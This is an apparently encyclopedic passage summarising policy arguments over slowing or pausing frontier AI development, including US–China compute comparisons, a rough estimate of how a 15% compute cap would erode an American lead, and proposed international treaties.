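Amodei supports pacing but considers stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He has written that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. MIRI's drafters estimated that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone, but they concluded instead that the limits must cover every country.

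The concern about China is partly about overhangs. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, Chinese developers can use methods that leak from American laboratories before the Americans lift their own limits. Lifland and colleagues replied that slowing American companies would slow China too. Chinese companies would have less to copy, because they learn from the answers of American models and may steal American methods.

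Parrack (2026) argued in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is in chips and would survive a slowdown in research. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable AI. The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's pace with part of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.

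These figures allow a rough estimate of how the 15% cap would affect the American laboratory's lead. Suppose both laboratories now spend 64% of their compute on capabilities research, and only the American one accepts the cap. It would have about 80% as much compute for research as its rival and would work about 90% as fast. Its lead would shrink by roughly five weeks a year, so a six-month lead would last about five years. This assumes that the relation between compute and research speed stays the same and that China steals nothing.

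Parrack discussed several ways the advantage could disappear. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies stayed separate, or export controls might fail. The United States might also misjudge its lead and fall behind. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions.

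Lifland wanted the United States to go much further. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead could last, and would probably require an agreement with China. In his view, the country should pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it was serious, then try to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

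An agreement might strengthen China. Under Plan A, China would nearly catch up with the United States in compute and would learn the newest algorithms, because companies would have to publish them. Forethought feared that if the agreement then broke down, China could win the race and establish a single global dictatorship, but it thought the plan reduced the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increased the risk of such a dictatorship.

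Other objections apply even if every country joins. Scher and colleagues accepted that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create powers that governments could abuse. They answered that without a treaty, a private company would probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Calero saw a risk in preparing even a mild slowdown too early, because a government able to slow AI may do so when another policy would work better. But a government that waits until a slowdown is urgent may lack the inspectors or information to adjust it, and may be left with the kind of fixed pause he wanted to avoid.
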